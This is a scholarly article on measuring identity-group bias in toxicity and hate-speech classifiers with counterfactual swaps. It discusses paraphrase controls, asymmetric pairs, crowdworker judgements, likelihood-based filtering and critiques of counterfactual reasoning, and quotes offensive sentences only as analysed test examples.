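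Finding a harmless rewording is hard. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical text is certain to preserve its meaning. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, it produces larger differences than it should, and the group effect is then compared with a baseline that is too high. Short comments offer even fewer harmless rewordings. "Some people are gay" could become "Certain people are gay", but "some" probably matters far less to a toxicity classifier than the last word does, so altering the same number of words doesn't make the two changes comparable. A tester could instead swap two names for the same group, such as "Jews" and "Jewish people", although one may sound ruder than the other.

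The choice of test sentences also affects the measured bias. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reports that the measured bias changed when researchers reworded existing templates by hand while keeping their meaning. A paraphrase control can show that a group effect is larger than ordinary noise in one set of sentences, but the size of that effect may differ in another set.

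### When one of the two names is unusual

A swap may also create a phrase people rarely write, an effect that a fluent paraphrase can't reproduce. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, studied this with sentences that named one of six racial groups. They asked language models of up to 13 billion parameters whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. For each group, they calculated how often a model wrongly classified a positive or neutral sentence as negative, then subtracted the average rate for all six groups. They kept the sign of the difference to see which groups fared worse.

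White people were often among the groups that fared worst. In one of the three sets of templates, most models misclassified sentences about them as negative significantly more often than average, and all models misclassified such sentences as positive significantly less often. The pattern was similar, though weaker in places, in the other two sets, and it persisted when the researchers prompted models directly instead of training them for the task.

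Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the cause is markedness: writers tend to name a group only when it departs from what readers assume by default. American writers refer to "a Black president" but rarely to "a White president", so a template that says "White" produces text unlike most of the model's training data. The same habit is behind Fryer and colleagues' example of "cisgender athletes", and it might also explain why the sentiment models that Czarnowska and colleagues tested rated terms for cisgender people as less positive.

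This explanation is still a hypothesis. Kohankhaki and colleagues say that testing it properly would require training a language model from scratch on text that names every group equally often. The effect may also be shrinking, since the average spread between the groups in wrongly negative ratings was 0.207 for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 0.020 for the newer Llama 3 with 8 billion.

For a toxicity classifier, this kind of oddness could hide bias as well as create it. Suppose a comment about "a teacher" scores 0.10, "a gay teacher" scores 0.50, and "a straight teacher" scores 0.20 only because the phrase is unusual. Swapping "gay" for "straight" then shows a difference of 0.30, although adding "gay" raised the score by 0.40. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing the version without any group, for example "a CEO" beside "a White CEO". This baseline is imperfect because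 some people who write "a CEO" mean one who isn't white. If a moderation system gives higher scores to comments containing "white", the people who write them are affected whatever the cause.

### When a language model is the classifier

A language model returns text rather than the score a conventional classifier returns, so a tester who asks it whether a comment is toxic has to decide how to obtain the score f(x).

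The most direct way is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. These don't vary at random for a fixed prompt, and the tester can calculate a CTF gap as usual. But Yang and colleagues note that testers can't see these probabilities in closed models such as Claude, and that the probabilities mean little when the answer is long and open-ended.

Without them, the tester can ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This creates another noise floor. If a model says "yes" half the time to both versions of a comment, and the tester collects ten answers to each, the two shares will differ by about 0.18 on average. With 100 answers each, the average difference is still about 0.06. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a low noise floor doesn't guarantee quality, since a model can be consistently wrong.

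Allowing for this randomness does not rule out ordinary sensitivity to wording. In the MedPerturb experiment, Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to every prompt and checked which edits changed the answers more than repetition alone did. This was true for 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In twelve of those 14, the edit had no significant effect when compared with a paraphrase. These twelve included gender swaps on two questions for the larger model. The two tests used different statistics, and the paraphrase test was more demanding in other ways too, so the choice of control may not account for all twelve.

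The result also depends on the prompt. In Kohankhaki and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3's accuracy on the same sentences ranged from 54% to 72%, depending on whether the prompt included examples, which ones, and whether it asked the model to reason first. When a response contained no recognisable label, the researchers picked one of the three labels at random, so two versions of a sentence can get different labels by chance. A language model's CTF gap therefore depends on the prompt, the settings and the rule for reading answers, as well as on the model.

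Many tests of language models treat inconsistency itself as the finding. For example, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who studied models that grade call centre workers, interpret systematic differences between versions of a transcript as evidence of "empirical unfairness" or sensitivity to the attribute they changed. If Yang and colleagues are right, that interpretation requires a comparison with transcripts that differ only in wording.

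### Recent audits of moderation systems

In their 2025 audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones. Their 34 pairs of terms produced 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from real posts. Their "CTF score" is the score with the dominant term minus the score with the marginalised one, so it is negative when the service rates the marginalised group's version as more hateful. They averaged it for each group and service, separately for hateful and harmless text, and reported 95% confidence intervals.

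LGBTQIA+ terms had the most negative scores in every sample and for every service. The average score was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service was strongly biased against Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless text, and OpenAI's seemed the least biased overall. In most samples, terms for Latino people scored slightly lower than the corresponding terms for white people.

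Hartmann and colleagues call the dominant group their baseline, but they didn't test any paraphrases. Their confidence intervals show whether an average is likely to differ from zero, but not whether the group or some other feature of the word is responsible. The intervals are also probably too narrow for the synthetic sentences, which reuse the same templates. Still, wording noise is unlikely to explain the main result. Random differences would mostly have cancelled in a signed average, and if the edits themselves raised scores, scores for the Latino terms should have risen too. Markedness would, if anything, have raised the scores of dominant terms such as "straight" and made the bias against gay people look smaller.

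*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) provides more direct evidence that moderation classifiers react to edits in general. It tested services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, as well as Perspective API, for fairness between groups and robustness to altered inputs, some of which a language model produced. It reports significant robustness problems, but warns that some alterations may have changed how harmful the text was. Such a robustness test could serve as the control for a swap test if both used the same comments and edits of similar size.

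A third design compares each group with all the others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models as hate speech classifiers, inserting each of seven groups into 421 templates from HateCheck, a standard set of test cases. For each group, it subtracted the error rate for the other six groups on the same sentences from the group's own error rate. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) above 0.95, but they consistently missed hate speech against some groups more often than against others.

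Differences in false alarms, by contrast, largely disappeared once every group appeared in the same sentences. They came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which the original test set includes for only some groups. This suggests that the newest classifiers, unlike the 2018 networks, don't overreact to some groups' names much more than to others'. They may still react to the names, because the test compares each group with the other six and would miss an increase in false alarms that was equal for all seven.

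## When two versions of a sentence should be scored differently

A paraphrase control can show that a classifier reacts to the group named and not just to a change of wording, but it can't show that the reaction is a mistake. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good toxicity classifier should give the first sentence a higher score. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs like this, where the swap changes what the sentence does or means and the two versions deserve different scores.

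A swap can also turn a harmless phrase into a toxic one. "Black power" is a slogan of the movement for Black rights in the United States, while "white power" is a slogan of white supremacists. Stereotypes cause similar problems, because a remark that insults one group may mean little when it is about another. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores in such cases can harm the more vulnerable group. A classifier can meet the requirement by giving the insult a lower toxicity score, which leaves it on the site.

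The CTF gap counts every difference in score as a fault. Some differences are correct, so a lower gap is an improvement only on pairs that should have equal scores.

### A test that mixes both kinds of pair

Suppose a test consists of ten pairs. Eight resemble "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", and deserve equal scores. The other two resemble "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", for which the right scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Four imaginary classifiers get these results:

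| Classifier | Difference on the 8 harmless pairs | Difference on the 2 insult pairs | CTF gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores every sentence correctly | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Ignores group names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overreacts to names in harmless sentences and misses the insult | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Makes both mistakes to a lesser degree | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The perfect classifier has the same gap as two bad ones, and the only classifier with a gap of zero gives the insult and its harmless copy the same score. Lowering the gap from 0.16 to 0 could therefore partly fix the third classifier or make the first much worse.

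If q is the share of asymmetric pairs, the calculation is:

CTF gap = (1 − q) × average difference on symmetric pairs + q × average difference on asymmetric pairs

The average gap should be zero for symmetric pairs. For asymmetric pairs it should equal the correct difference between the scores, but the gap doesn't record whether that difference is in the right direction. The formal condition also penalises correct differences, since the perfect classifier violates it at any tolerance below 0.80.

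The definition of CTF would work as intended if the generation function, Φ, left out every counterfactual that deserves a different score. But someone has to identify those counterfactuals. Garg and colleagues point out that the size and direction of the asymmetry depend on the task and on the cultural sensitivities of the system's users, so they settled for a rule of thumb.

### Separating toxic from non-toxic comments

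They measure the gap separately for comments that human raters labelled non-toxic and those labelled toxic, and concentrate on the non-toxic ones. They give two reasons.

Toxic comments can have more asymmetric counterfactuals than non-toxic ones partly because of how many identity terms make the sentence an attack. Suppose a comment contains no swear word or threat, and is an attack with one of the 35 main identity terms but harmless with the other 34. If the original is the attack, all 34 of its counterfactuals are harmless, so every pair is asymmetric, meaning its two versions should be scored differently. If the original is harmless, only one of its counterfactuals is an attack, and the other 33 pairs deserve equal scores. If three terms make the sentence an attack, 94% of pairs are asymmetric for a toxic original and 9% for a non-toxic one.

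The other reason is that people who repeat a stereotype usually aim it at the group it is about. Hardly anyone writes the same sentence about a group it doesn't fit, so the harmless version is rarely the original sentence.

Fryer and colleagues provide some support for this reasoning. They substituted Christian words in 200 non-toxic comments about Islam, and their raters judged that every new version deserved the same label as the original. The same was true of every comment in smaller samples on Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people. However, the raters were three of the researchers, and the substitutions ran only from a minority to a majority group, which removes a possible target from the comment. They didn't test the reverse, and turning a harmless remark about Christians into one about Muslims could create a target. They left out toxic comments because many in the collection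 are toxic only because of a slur, and replacing the slur makes the comment harmless.

Garg and colleagues concede that excluding toxic comments removes many asymmetric pairs but not all. A harmless comment about "black power", for example, stays in the test. The rule also removes many valid pairs. "Jews are stupid" is an insult whichever group it names, and a classifier should recognise it every time. A tester who excludes toxic comments doesn't check whether a classifier protects all groups equally against open abuse, and would have missed the problem with skin colour that Bauer and colleagues found on toxic phrases.

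The split may also fail for other tasks, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge for sentiment analysis. In toxicity detection, the asymmetry usually comes from an attack on a group, which is labeled toxic. In sentiment analysis, the original sentence in an asymmetric pair can have either label. "The town elected its first Black mayor" sounds like good news, while "The town elected its first white mayor" may not. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' example, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", either sentence could be the original. Dropping all the negative texts, or all the positive ones, would leave many asymmetric pairs in the test.

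### Templates in which the group makes no difference

Garg and colleagues tested template sentences, such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE", in which only the adjective determines whether the sentence is toxic. Changing the name doesn't change whether the sentence is an insult or a compliment, so the scores should match. Templates also let the tester decide how often each group appears and how many of the sentences are toxic.

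Fryer and colleagues note that template sentences often sound unnatural and look quite different from the text a classifier has to handle. The exact wording also matters. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewording the templates changed the measured bias by anything from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase, depending on the task. And because templates exclude sentences such as "That's so gay", they can't show whether a classifier recognises such sentences as insults, so the imaginary classifier that ignores group names would pass a template test perfectly.

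The symmetry also depends on which adjectives and phrases the tester chooses. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) describes a benchmark that applied each of 16 stereotypes from earlier research to every group on its list. The claim that women should not work in science and technology is a stereotype, but the same claim about Asians is not, and may even contradict the usual one. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a slight, because it may imply that the speaker expected otherwise, but Wang notes that members of other marginalised groups are unlikely to hear it that way. A tester who assumed that "articulate" was positive for every group would wrongly expect equal scores for some pairs.

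### Asking people which pairs deserve equal treatment

The examples so far rely on researchers' own sense of which swaps are fair. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, put the question to crowdworkers, and a 2023 version of the paper reports the results. They altered real comments from the Civil Comments collection in three ways:

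- Word replacement swapped terms from the 50-term list that Garg and colleagues had used.
- Style transfer used one neural network to find the words that marked a group and another to fill the blanks with words for a different group.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, rewrote comments on instruction.

Each method supplied 240 pairs: 80 that swapped male and female, 80 Christian and Muslim, and 80 black and white. Within each set of 80, half the swaps went in each direction. Nine workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each pair. Pilot runs had attracted many bots and people who misunderstood the task, so workers first had to answer nine out of ten easy examples correctly.

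The main question was whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment but not the other. Workers could answer that the moderator must treat both alike, that it would be acceptable to delete (a) but not (b), that it would be acceptable to delete (b) but not (a), or that either choice would be acceptable. They also said whether the swap had changed the group correctly and kept the rest of the content.

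| Method | Unfair to treat differently, all answers | Unfair, majority votes | Group changed correctly, majority votes | Content kept, majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% | 89.5% | 87.9% |

For word replacement, the majority accepted different treatment in only six of the 240 pairs. The percentages imply 30 such pairs across the three methods: 17 that swapped black and white, eight that swapped gender and five that swapped religion.

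The 30 may not all be asymmetric counterfactuals in the sense of "That's so gay". Some swaps failed, as when word replacement made Barack Obama white, and most workers did not think those pairs called for equal treatment. The true share of asymmetric pairs may therefore be even lower. However, Dorner and colleagues left out sexual orientation, the subject of the problem's best-known example, because their methods produced too few successful swaps between gay and straight.

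Majority votes also hide disagreement. For word replacement, 14.1% of individual answers accepted different treatment, or about 1.3 of the nine workers per pair. If this dissent were random, dissenters would be the majority for about one pair out of 240. They were the majority for six, which suggests that a few pairs drew real objections and that much of the remaining dissent was scattered.

### A wider range of swaps

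Agreement was lower in a separate set of 500 pairs. Five workers per pair predicted what the average American would consider fair. The majority favoured similar treatment for 78.8% of the pairs, as did 70.9% of individual answers. The wording of the question probably doesn't explain the drop, because workers in the 720-pair study had also predicted the average American's view, and their predictions almost matched their own views.

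Dorner and colleagues also used different pairs, drawn at random from a pool that was built with longer word lists and included swaps between different kinds of group, such as men for Hindus. One pair was "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" and the same question addressed to "You Hindus". Workers often rejected such pairs, because the name of the group can make the question sound mocking. In this example the swap makes a harmless question worse, which Garg and colleagues expected to be rare.

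The usual CTF rule also swaps terms across kinds of group, replacing "gay" with "Muslim" as readily as with "straight", which makes it more like the 500-pair set than the 720-pair study. But the pool also contained failures that a plain swap would not produce, such as GPT-3 rewrites unrelated to the original. So the share of valid pairs in an ordinary CTF test may well lie between 78.8% and 97.5%.

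Since nobody can judge every pair by hand, Dorner and colleagues trained a filter on 5,490 labelled pairs to detect those that deserved different treatment. Its best balanced accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. At that setting, it correctly identified 47% of the pairs that deserved different treatment and wrongly rejected 13% of those that deserved the same treatment. Among the 500 pairs, that means about 49 correct rejections and 52 mistaken ones, so about half of the rejected pairs should have been kept.

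Unreliable labels were part of the difficulty, because most training pairs had an answer from only one worker. The researchers collected two more answers for 500 pairs that the worker and the filter had both considered valid, choosing those about which the filter was least certain. The majority then reversed the verdict for 47% of them. (Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues filter pairs without human labels, by comparing how likely a language model finds each version.)

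The choice of pairs also affects which classifiers look fair. Dorner and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers with CLP, using different sets of pairs. They then measured consistency, the share of pairs in which both versions got the same label:

| Training | Consistent on pairs from the 50-term list | Consistent on style-transfer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No CLP | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| CLP with the 50-term list | 98.3% | 86.3% |
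| CLP with style-transfer pairs | 95.3% | 95.4% |

The classifier trained on the 50-term list had a flip rate of 1.7% on pairs from that list and 13.7% on style-transfer pairs. A tester who used only the list would have concluded that the classifier's predictions rarely flipped. Training on the more varied style-transfer pairs carried over much better to the word list than the reverse.

### Rare exceptions in important places

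These results support using swaps as a test and allow a rough estimate of how many flips are faults. Without CLP, the classifier flipped on about 21.5% of all pairs in the mixed pool, and on 17.9% of the pairs that a majority of workers thought deserved similar treatment. If the 500 judged pairs are typical of the pool, valid pairs account for about two-thirds of the flips (0.788 × 0.179 / 0.215 = 0.66). The remaining third may include correct responses to a changed meaning. The flip rate on such a pool therefore overstates the problem, although most of the flips it counts are faults.

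The exceptions may still be concentrated among toxic comments, where moderation matters most. Suppose that 1,000 comments name a group, that 100 of them are toxic, and that 25 of those are toxic only because of the group they name. Those 25 are 2.5% of all the comments but a quarter of the toxic ones. A classifier that ignored group names would look excellent on the whole collection but miss all 25. Dorner and colleagues break down their workers' answers by method and type of group, but not by whether the original comment was toxic, so their averages don't show whether the exceptions cluster in this way.

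Even a few asymmetric pairs matter when gaps are very small. If 2.5% of pairs are asymmetric and the right difference for each is 0.8, a perfect classifier has a gap of 0.02, which is larger than the 0.012 for Garg and colleagues' CLP networks. Their comments may have contained fewer asymmetric pairs, so this doesn't prove that their networks had become too uniform. A large gap on non-toxic comments is a good warning sign, but pushing a small gap closer to zero may not improve the classifier.

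The workers' answers also fit the flip rate better than the gap, because they are about deletion, not scores. Two versions of an insult may both deserve deletion even though one does more harm. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that relative harm matters because moderators often decide how far to escalate a comment and how much human attention to give it, as well as whether to remove it. If a site uses scores to rank comments for review, two versions of a comment can deserve the same label but different scores.

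### Who should judge the pairs

Deciding which version is worse requires a view about harm, and Wang and colleagues argue that testers should state theirs. In one of their question sets, a language model has to pick the more harmful of two phrases, such as "What do Africans do to buy food? Take loans" and the same joke about Europeans. They count the joke about Africans as the right answer, on the stated premise that an offensive remark does more harm if it reinforces an existing stereotype about a marginalised group. Anyone who rejects the premise can leave out that question set. They also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. Preferring equal treatment is also a value judgement, though tests that rely on it often don't say so.

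Crowdworkers are a convenient source of judgements, but it isn't obvious that their judgements should be decisive. The workers in Dorner and colleagues' study all lived in the United States, and the researchers did not recruit them for being affected by the moderation or for expertise in discrimination law or hate speech. The researchers therefore advise against using the labels directly to evaluate fairness in high-stakes systems. Majority voting is a particular problem when only one of nine workers recognises a coded insult and that worker belongs to the group it targets, because the other eight will outvote them.

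Other voting rules give very different tests. Dorner and colleagues mention requiring equal treatment whenever at least one participant asks for it, which would keep nearly all 720 pairs in their study. The opposite rule, dropping a pair whenever anyone accepts different treatment, would remove about three-quarters of the word-replacement pairs if dissent were spread evenly among them. They also mention methods that keep track of who disagrees instead of reducing the answers to a single vote.

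Newer language models don't resolve the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave ten models the question sets that depend on value judgements, including the one about harmful phrases. They had each model first decide whether the groups called for different treatment, then answer. This usually improved the final answers, but the first decision was often badly wrong. Different treatment was correct for half of the questions about harmful phrases, but GLM-5.1 chose it for all of them, Kimi-K2.6 for 98.9% and GPT-5.6-Luna for 32.6%. A tester who used these models to remove asymmetric pairs would get a different test depending on the model.

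The right judges also depend on what the classifier is for. Dorner and colleagues give the example of two biographies that differ only in gender. An employer should treat them alike, but a dating site doesn't have to. They recommend collecting judgements from experts and from the people each system affects, and rechecking those judgements from time to time, because language and social attitudes change.

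## Stereotypes and the limits of changing only the group

"I don't feel safe when Muslims board my flight" contains no insult and doesn't mention terrorism. Readers infer the accusation from the stereotype that links Muslims to terrorism. Replacing "Muslims" with "Buddhists" removes that implication and makes the sentence merely puzzling, because the stereotype doesn't apply to Buddhists.

Such sentences are harder to spot than "That's so gay", where the identity term is used as an insult. "Muslims" is the ordinary name of a group, so a list of terms with a second meaning would not help. Garg and colleagues excluded toxic comments, which removes many asymmetric counterfactuals but also many valid ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed a more selective method in 2020 and developed it further in 2021. For each swap, they used a language model to decide whether the counterfactual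 was similar enough to the original that both should get the same score.

### A biased model as a filter

The remedy makes use of a fault in language models. People often write about Muslims and terrorism together, so a model trained on their text rates a sentence about terrorism as more likely with "Muslim" in it than with another group's name. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues chose GPT-2 because earlier research had found strong stereotypes in it. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word from the words before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-likelihood of the sentence:

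log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁), summed over every word xᵢ

The filter replaces the identity term with every other term on the list. It keeps a counterfactual only if it is at least as likely as the original:

P(x′) ≥ P(x)

One example in the 2021 paper is a hateful sentence that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. The sentence should stay hateful if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics" but not if it is replaced with "women", and the likelihoods are supposed to distinguish these cases. Training then pushes the classifier towards equal scores only for the original and the counterfactuals that pass this likelihood test.

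To test whether likelihood identifies stereotypes, the researchers drew 15 million random posts from the far-right social network Gab. About 2 million of them mentioned exactly one of 77 identity terms. The researchers ranked each of these posts by likelihood among 64 counterfactuals. The 2020 paper reports that the original ranked first in 2.9% of posts and in the top tenth in 13.9%. Random ranking of 65 versions would give about 1.5% and 10%, so the original ranked only slightly better than chance. When the original ranked second, the top-ranked term belonged to the same social category, such as race or gender, in 86.03% of cases.

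The researchers treated the posts whose original term ranked first as the most stereotypical, and had people check the rankings in two ways:

| Task | Posts | Choices | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing term in a post whose original term ranked first | 500 | 4 | 74.88% correct | 25% |
| Choose the swap that better preserves the post's hatefulness and likelihood | 250 | 2 | 63.07% agreement with GPT-2 | 50% |

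People could usually tell which group the 500 posts were about with the group terms removed, so the remaining text does point to a particular group. But all 500 came from the higher-ranked 2.9%. Lower-ranked posts weren't tested in the same way, so we don't know whether people would have recovered their missing terms as often.

The two-way choice is closer to what the filter has to do, and GPT-2 did only 13 percentage points better than chance on it. The annotators agreed with one another at least 71% of the time, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the result. The annotators were the paper's own authors. They had not seen the posts before, and they preferred expert annotators because earlier research had found experts better than novices at labelling hate speech. But they knew what the method was supposed to find and wanted annotators who shared a definition of stereotypes,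 so outsiders might have agreed with GPT-2 less often.

### One pair, two verdicts

The CTF gap, |f(x) − f(x′)|, is the same whichever sentence is the original, but the filter's decision can change. The filter keeps a pair only if the counterfactual is at least as likely as the original, so unless the two sentences are equally likely, it keeps the pair only when the less likely one is the original.

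The next table applies the rule to the sentence about the flight, using invented log-likelihoods. A difference of 3 means one version is about 20 times as likely as the other.

| Original | Log-likelihood | Counterfactuals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | −38 | none |
| Arabs | −39 | Muslims |
| Christians | −41 | Muslims, Arabs |
| Buddhists | −44 | Muslims, Arabs, Christians |

The four terms form six pairs. If every term takes a turn as the original, as in a template test, each pair is compared twice, and the filter removes one of the two comparisons. The average difference is therefore the same with or without the filter.

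The filter does more on real comments, because people usually aim a stereotype at the group it is about. Most comments like this one would name Muslims, and the filter would exclude their counterfactuals as intended. But if somebody writes the version about Buddhists, the filter keeps "Muslims" as a replacement. Training then pushes the scores of the odd but harmless comment about Buddhists and the accusation against Muslims closer together, which the filter was meant to prevent.

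An appendix to the 2021 paper presents this direction as an advantage for hateful posts, because the classifier learns to treat them like their more stereotypical versions. That makes sense if the original is hateful, since a more stereotypical version is unlikely to be harmless. But the filter also applies to harmless originals, where this reasoning doesn't help. A symmetric rule would keep a pair only if the two log-likelihoods were within a fixed distance of each other. It would give the same result in both directions, but somebody would have to choose the distance.

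### What else makes a sentence likely

Likelihood also depends on how common a word is. "Taoist philosophers wrote about yin and yang" makes more sense than the same sentence about Christian philosophers. But suppose GPT-2 assigns the words after the identity term ten times as much probability when the term is "Taoist", and assigns "Christian" 50 times as much probability as "Taoist" at the start of a sentence. The Christian version is then five times as likely overall, and the filter accepts it. The filter may also reject "Taoist" as a replacement for "Christian" in a neutral sentence only because the word is rare. Small groups would then seldom appear as replacements, and the test would provide little information about how the classifier treats them.

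Word frequency could also explain part of the Gab results. Common terms appear in more of the original posts, and GPT-2 tends to give common words higher probabilities. The original posts could therefore rank better than chance even if the rest of the text had no influence on the ranking. The average rank also varied widely between terms, with a standard deviation of 15.33 places. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attribute this to different amounts of stereotyping, but differences in word frequency would have a similar effect.

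Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, compare sentences such as "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". "John" may be more common than "Shaniqua" in the training text, so to reduce the effect of this difference, they measure only how likely the shared words are, given the words that differ. They use masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They hide one shared word at a time and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden words. They knew of no practical way to make this calculation reliably for models like GPT-2, which read from left to right.

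Even with this correction, likelihood is a weak guide to stereotypes. Nangia and colleagues tested three masked language models on 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers, in which one sentence was more stereotypical than the other. The models rated the more stereotypical sentence as likelier in 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0% of pairs. Rates well above 50% are worrying in a study of bias, but a filter that relied on likelihood to recognise stereotypes would get about one pair in three wrong even at the highest of these rates.

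### The filter in Dutch

Bauer and colleagues applied the same rule to 2,649 Dutch posts and kept 49,104 counterfactuals, about 22% of the possible swaps if each post named one group. They judged the results unrealistic. Some were even ungrammatical, although ungrammatical sentences should be less likely than correct ones.

Their paper also shows how the filter can work against the purpose of the test. In its opening example, an unfair classifier gives "All Moroccans are troublemakers" a 98% probability of being hateful and "All Dutch are troublemakers" only 10%. The first sentence expresses a stereotype about Moroccans, so a filter that worked as intended would probably reject "Dutch" as a replacement. The tester would then not see the difference that Bauer and colleagues consider unfair.

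Despite the poor sentences, the classifier trained on them had the smallest average gap in labels of the five in the study. Its average gap was 0.10, compared with 0.24 before the extra training and 0.13 to 0.16 with three other ways of making counterfactuals. The gap fell from 0.36 to 0.001 on non-toxic phrases but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on toxic ones. The toxic phrases should get the same label for every group, so the classifier got worse on them.

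The other methods raised the toxic gap even more, to between 0.26 and 0.32. The likelihood filter may have selected more useful sentences, but it also supplied more than twice as many as any other method. Bauer and colleagues did not test the methods with equal amounts of data, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

### Should the gap on stereotypes be high or low?

Both papers by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report the score for templates and for sentences from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical sentences written by crowdworkers. The researchers substituted their identity terms into the StereoSet sentences. According to both papers, a fair classifier should have a low gap on the templates, but they differ on what gap it should have on the stereotypes.

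The 2020 paper predicts a larger gap for stereotypical sentences because swapping the group changes their meaning, so a fair classifier should be allowed to score the versions differently. The 2021 paper predicts "lower CTF scores" for the same kind of sentence, on the grounds that a fair model will ignore the counterfactuals.

The table compares their results for classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront. The two papers measure the gap on different scales, so only figures from the same year are comparable.

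| Classifier | 2020, stereotypes | 2020, templates | 2021, stereotypes | 2021, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for bias | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Identity terms masked | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| CLP on non-hateful posts, all swaps | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| CLP with the likelihood filter | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

In both years, the filtered method has the lowest gap on stereotypes. This is a success by the 2021 paper's standard but a disappointment by the 2020 paper's, and the researchers acknowledge that their method did not raise the gap as expected. In the 2020 columns, only the uncorrected classifier has a clearly higher gap on stereotypes than on templates, but its gap of 0.43 on templates shows that it was also too sensitive to group names where they should not have mattered.

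The 2021 expectation is hard to reconcile with the reason for the filter. The filter exempts unlikely counterfactuals from the training penalty so that the classifier can score them differently, which removes the pressure towards a low gap on stereotypes. If the gap falls anyway, the classifier has probably learned to give less weight to group names everywhere, including in sentences where the name matters.

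The 2020 expectation also fails for some stereotypes, because a changed meaning doesn't always call for a different score:

| Pair | Appropriate toxicity scores | Appropriate difference |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't feel safe when Muslims / Buddhists board my flight" | high / low | large |
| "All Muslims / Buddhists are terrorists" | high / high | small |
| "Asian / white people are good at maths" | low / low | small |

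Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues make part of this point when they explain their result by saying that stereotypical content isn't always hateful. A gap of 0.04 would be far too low if the test were full of sentences like the first, but about right if they were like the third. Without a label for each version, readers can't tell from the gap whether the classifier treats stereotypes well.

StereoSet has no such labels because it was designed to test whether language models prefer stereotypical statements about a group. Its items therefore mostly vary what a sentence says about the group and keep the group the same. Many of the items are also faulty. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined samples from the collection and found that only 6% of the single-sentence items, and none of the items with a separate context sentence, were free of the problems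 it identified. One item about race begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, and another treats the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim as a stereotype. The paper's standard was strict and counted even minor grammatical errors. Nangia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check a sample of StereoSet's single-sentence items and found 62% of them valid.

In the 2021 results, the row for masked terms should contain zeros, because a classifier that never sees the identity terms can't react to them. The row's values are instead identical to those of the uncorrected classifier, which suggests that the researchers tested it without masking or made a mistake in the table. The appendix describes the score as an average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, yet the uncorrected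 classifier trained on Gab posts scores 2.22 on stereotypes. Cosine similarity is also higher when outputs are more alike, so a low score would be worse than a high one.

### Can the group change while everything else stays the same?

A more fundamental objection, first made about people, is that changing the group always changes something else too. The likelihood filter is based on the assumption that stereotypes are exceptions, and that once they are removed, only the group changes in the remaining sentences.

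Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, criticises the usual way of detecting racial discrimination in American law and social science. Researchers compare two people whom they take to be identical except for race, and attribute any difference in treatment to race alone. In a typical experiment, they send employers the same résumé under names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the two applicants are not identical apart from race, even if every line of their résumés matches. This objection is separate from the practical problem that researchers can't change someone's race, which such experiments get around.

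The argument starts from the view, common among social scientists, that race is not a biological trait. Slavery, colonisation, segregation and other practices turned skin colour and other signs into markers of social position. They also affect what a person's other characteristics mean. Suppose both résumés list a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may assume that a Black applicant's diploma represents a weaker education. The researcher could choose a mostly white school for both applicants, or add a test score, but the employer may interpret those differently too. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the qualifications.

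If a man and a woman apply for a job with the same résumé and wearing the same skirt, the skirt means something different on each of them. The experiment can show that the employer treated them differently, but whether rejecting the man would be discriminatory depends on what people think employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

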